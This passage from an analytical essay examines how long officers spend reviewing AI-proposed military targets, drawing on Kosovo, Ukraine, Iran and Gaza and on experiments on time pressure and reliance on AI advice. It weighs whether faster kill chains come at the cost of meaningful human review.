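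In the last two weeks of the Kosovo war, headquarters let pilots attack targets inside a marked circle without asking first. Attacks became easier, but this can't be attributed to delegation alone, because a rebel offensive had just forced Serbian troops to leave their hiding places and gather in larger groups, which made them more visible.

Delegating approval can remove a reviewer as well as reduce waiting. In a hypothetical case, a local officer examines a target for two minutes and sends it to headquarters, where it waits for 10 minutes before a second officer examines it for three. If the local officer is authorized to approve the target alone, the time falls from 15 minutes to two. The 13 minutes saved include 10 minutes of waiting and the three minutes the second officer would have spent examining the target.

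The loss from removing a second review depends on what the second officer could see. If each officer catches 80 percent of wrong targets and they make their mistakes independently, one reviewer lets 20 percent through and two let 4 percent through. But if the second officer has only the first one's description, as often happened in Kosovo, their mistakes are not independent and the second review adds much less. For the satellite-image project in Ukraine that bypassed the central review in Kyiv, the loss depends on whether the Kyiv reviewers had information that the brigades lacked.

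The position of the weapon can matter more than any of this. Leaf said that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. Marzolf's *Time-Critical Targeting* therefore proposed weapons that wait over an area before a target appears, supported by constant surveillance. The Air Force had already put missiles on Predators, so the aircraft that found a target could also attack it. In the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an officer described a B-1 crew in Iraq who received a new target while flying home from a planned mission, then went on to help soldiers under attack.

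Aircraft over Iran also received new targets during their missions. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) reported 200 such attacks in one night, about twice the campaign's daily average for dynamic targets. Maven may have found the targets and matched them with aircraft, but the attacks needed no new flight from base because the aircraft were already in the air.

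Keeping a sensor overhead saves time in a similar way. Andreasen reports that a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armored brigade at a US training center in Germany. The Ukrainians had drones watching continuously, crews in direct contact with each other, shared software and the authority to act. The Americans saw parts of the fight but couldn't pass the information on quickly enough. Because the Ukrainians had all these advantages at once, the exercise can't show how much the software contributed.

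### Two ways to reach four minutes

You can't tell from a mission's total time what happened to human review. Suppose a battalion cuts an artillery mission from 20 minutes to four. The table shows two ways it might have done so.

| Stage | Old mission | New mission, long review | New mission, short review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying the report | 7 minutes | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Retyping | 4 minutes | None | None |
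| Human review | 2 minutes | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Clearance of fires | 4 minutes | 45 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Gun preparation | 3 minutes | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Total | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |

Both new missions could be reported as a fivefold improvement. With the long review, the officer examines the target for as long as before, and all the time saved comes from the other stages. The short review gives the officer only one-sixth of the original time, partly because clearance and gun preparation didn't speed up as much.

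If the whole process now takes less time than the review alone once did, the review must have become shorter or must now happen before timing starts. The Khartiia officer's figure of three to five minutes isn't enough to show either, because nobody has said how long the old review took. The American officer's estimate of 80 targets an hour covers only the review.

The officer's long review, at 120 seconds, would also be hard to keep. It took up a tenth of the old mission and takes up half of the new one. If the battalion's commander now asked for a three-minute mission, the review would be the largest block of time left to cut.

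## Controlled experiments: what people can check in seconds or minutes

Cutting an officer's review from 120 seconds to 20 matters only if the other 100 seconds would have changed some decisions. No army seems to have published a test of this. But researchers have timed people judging a machine's advice on logic puzzles, tissue samples and simulated drone strikes, and some counted how often people accepted wrong advice.

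### Time before the advice and time after it

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of American ambulance crews, summarizes earlier research as showing that people rely more on AI advice when they have little time to look before seeing it, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. The experiments it cites don't quite support either claim, though both sound plausible.

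For the second claim, they cite a 2021 study of medical decisions and Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Cao and her colleagues had people answer spatial reasoning and counting problems alone, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them give a final answer. They limited the time before and after the suggestion separately. People with more time after the suggestion were more likely to follow it, which is close to the opposite of what Hou and colleagues report. The effect of time before the suggestion depended on the task.

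Participants mostly stuck to their first answers, so some may have needed the extra time to accept that they had been wrong. A higher rate of following advice can mean that people accepted more good advice, more bad advice, or both, so it doesn't show that extra time made them gullible.

For the first claim, Hou and colleagues cite *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), which did not vary the time before the advice separately from other factors. In one of the main conditions, the advice appeared together with the problem. This is closer to the situation of an officer who first sees an image with Maven's yellow box already drawn on it.

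In their larger experiment, 316 people recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of if-then rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw on-screen timers, including one that recommended 60 seconds per alien, and others had no timer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. With half marks for second-best answers, it scored 0.70.

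Among people who saw the advice from the start, the timers cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, and acceptance of wrong or second-best advice rose from 41 to 59 percent. Their average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, while the average for people working without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. People in a hurry therefore did much better with the AI than without it, but an army that measured only average accuracy would not notice that they also caught fewer of its mistakes.

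Another group had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their minds. Under time pressure they accepted 44 percent of the flawed advice instead of 59 percent, and took 55 seconds per alien instead of 41. A targeting cell could similarly have the officer write down what is in the image before the software displays its label, which would add a few seconds per target.

The evidence is mixed. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. People accepted flawed advice 56 percent of the time with a timer and 51 percent without one, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small difference is that people kept working fast after the timer was removed. If officers do the same, a unit that learns to approve targets quickly in a hectic week may keep doing so in a quiet one.

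### Ten seconds or twenty-five

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested times close to the 20-second review that an Israeli officer described. In its first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and a model's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. The researchers told them the model was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of the predictions they saw were right.

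The researchers had planted eight errors by reversing correct predictions that a trained participant had a fair chance of getting right. People accepted 52 percent of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 33 percent when they had 25. The experiment was small, and its margin of error is wide. The 15 extra seconds may have reduced acceptance by as little as 1.5 percentage points or as much as 27.

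People rejected about 10 percent of the other 28 predictions, however long they had. By the paper's figures, seven of these 28 were also wrong, so people accepted at least four wrong predictions even if every rejection was justified. They apparently knew nothing about those students that the model didn't, so extra seconds didn't help them spot the errors.

Experts can do better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology specialists, most of them with at least 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate beside each image. For half of the images they had a 10-second timer, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made many errors on some of the others.

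The program improved the specialists' estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases a specialist gave up a correct answer for the program's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. The timer didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, measured reliance on the program from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). Reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the timer. More experienced specialists relied on the program less.

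The "larger errors" are hard to translate into targeting, because a pathologist's estimate can be off by 5 points or by 30, while an officer either approves a strike or doesn't.

### Cadets deciding on drone strikes

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of tasks that resemble military work. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure affected their performance with or without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People caught fewer of the system's errors when they had only 12 seconds.

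Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage study for the opposite point, that people in a hurry relied on the aid less. Both descriptions can be right, because a hurried person may ignore good advice and still accept a lot of bad advice.

Salatino and her colleagues then ran their own experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire might put friendly troops at risk.

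Participants attacked in 96 percent of the clearly justified cases, 2 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The paper reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. It also doesn't report how accurate the AI was or how often participants accepted bad advice, so its results can't confirm the authors' prediction that time pressure would make participants rely too much on the AI.

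Participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice and from 73 to 71 when they had only 4 seconds. These differences are statistically significant but small, at about 3 percent and 1 percent of the scale.

The cadets' good record in the clear cases is weak evidence of how well 4-second reviews work in war. The scenario included information about the enemies present and the risk to civilians, which an officer looking at a drone image has to work out.

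| Study | Participants | Longer and shorter time | AI accuracy | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | 47 online workers | 25 and 10 seconds | 58% | 33% rose to 52% (planted errors) | 67% fell to 48% (planted errors) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment, advice shown first | Part of a group of 316 | 76 and 41 seconds on average | Score of 0.70 | 41% rose to 59%, including second-best advice | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.74 |
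| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology specialists | No limit and 10 seconds | Very accurate on about half of the images | About 7% reversals, no more often under time pressure | Better with AI; larger errors after reversals under time pressure |
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 cadets and officers | 15 and 4 seconds | Not reported | Not reported | No reported effect on attack rates |

Wood and colleagues point to work by Paul Lushenko (2026) on how AI affects strategic-level decision-making in the US military. At that level the issue may be whether to use force at all, and how an officer decides that may not predict how carefully he checks the fortieth possible target he reviews in a morning.

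### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second and third compared people with software on planning problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a given set of targets. After the first, a colonel said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

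Major General Robert Claude gave the times for the second experiment at a conference in September. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which it calculated as a 400-fold difference per plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that the software took 10 seconds and staff took 16 minutes to produce a single plan, a 96-fold difference. Claude also said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

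The official account of that experiment, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It says that 70 percent of the plans were valid and that one adjustment could raise this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about three plans in a batch of ten won't work, and somebody has to find them. If checking each plan took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20, longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves.

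The software did much better in the third experiment, which involved American, Canadian and British personnel. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley also calls the software "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves almost two minutes, so that figure must come from a different comparison.

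Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, described its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool, however, had cleaned up all the data and reworked the spreadsheets so its software could use them.

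The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, using carefully prepared data, and the 48 percent figure is for people in general, performing below their usual standard. The set-up probably doesn't explain all of a gap that large, though. Software can probably now draft some battle plans faster and better than a tired or inexperienced staff.

None of these times measures human review. Drafting a plan is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process, and the published results don't show how long people took to check the software's drafts or how many bad ones they caught. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the drafts as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone still has to find the missing 20 percent, which may be harder in a plan they didn't write.

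### A farmer in a field

The next example is an anecdote from actual operations, not an experiment. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson said that an early Maven algorithm very quickly detected a farmer walking across a field where American forces were about to strike, while people took "something like 40 seconds" to notice him. They called off the strike in time.

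If those 40 seconds began when people started looking at the video, a 20-second review would have ended before anyone saw the farmer, and a 45-second review would have ended only five seconds after. A software alert in the first few seconds could have given the crew the rest of the time to confirm what they were seeing.

Manson didn't say whether the algorithm's detection prompted people to look again or they found the farmer on their own. She gave no number for false alarms, though she said early Maven models mistook trees for people. People tell this story because the strike didn't happen. If neither the algorithm nor the crew had noticed the man, nobody would have reported a time.

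### Applying the results to 20 seconds, 45 seconds and 2 minutes

The times in these experiments include some shorter and some longer than the 20-second review from Gaza, and come close to the 45 seconds that one American officer's estimate implies. None of the experiments tested a fixed limit as long as the 2 minutes he needed before Maven.

How much a person can check in a given number of seconds depends on the task. A pathologist can make a rough estimate in 10 seconds because that is how the job is normally done. An officer may need even less to recognize a tank in an open field. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group can mean comparing phone records, reports and images, and 20 seconds isn't enough to open them all. When people have less time than a check requires, they tend to accept more wrong advice. The direction of this effect carries over to other tasks better than its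 measured sizes, such as 41 to 59 percent, which come from experiments involving fictional aliens and students.

Targeting officers are trained, and experience made the pathologists rely on the program less. Officers also have far more at stake than the online workers, who could earn a bonus of a few dollars at most. I expect both training and higher stakes to help, but high stakes don't guarantee that people use software well. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article by researchers who have run studies of safety-critical work since 2020, reports that access to AI tools can make people perform much worse.

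Fatigue probably makes the real job harder. The online sessions lasted around half an hour, but an officer may review targets for a whole shift, night after night. Errors may also be much rarer than in the experiments. Participants in *Deciding Fast and Slow* saw 15 wrong predictions among 36. If a targeting program is wrong once in 100 proposals, an officer who reviews 80 an hour sees less than one error an hour on average. Salatino and colleagues cite research linking very reliable automation to overreliance, so the officer could well miss a larger share of errors than the online workers did.

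That wouldn't necessarily make the outcome worse. If a program makes 1,000 proposals and 40 percent are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 200 through. If only 1 percent are wrong, 10 get through even if the reviewer catches none. But a reviewer who catches none might be slow to notice if the program's accuracy suddenly dropped.

### Why more time is sometimes useless

The planted errors and the other wrong predictions in *Deciding Fast and Slow* show when time helps. It helped with errors that people had the knowledge to recognize and made no visible difference to the rest. A simple model extends this to a targeting officer:

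*share of wrong targets stopped = E × D × R*

*E* is the share of wrong targets for which the officer has evidence that would reveal the mistake. *D* is the share of those mistakes that he detects in the time he has, and *R* is the share of detected mistakes that he can stop. Giving him more time raises only *D*.

If *E* is 50 percent, *R* is 90 percent, and *D* is taken from the planted errors (48 percent with 10 seconds and 67 percent with 25), the officer stops 22 percent of wrong targets with the short review and 30 percent with the long one. With the short review and revealing evidence for every wrong target, he stops 43 percent. The values of *E* and *R* are invented, but the example shows how better evidence can help more than extra time. In practice, more evidence also takes longer to read.

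The evidence also has to be independent of whatever misled the software. Rosbach and colleagues looked separately at cases where the specialist's first estimate was wrong. The program's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was close to the specialist's and wrong in the same direction, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. An officer and a program that both drew on the same outdated database entry can reinforce an error in the same way.

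*R* hardly features in the experiments because participants could usually reject the advice with a click. They had no superior who wanted more targets or asked them to justify a refusal. An officer whose orders tell him to adopt a program's list, or whose commander counts approvals, has much less freedom to refuse. If he can't refuse, *R* is zero, and he stops no wrong targets whether he looks at each one for 20 seconds or an hour.
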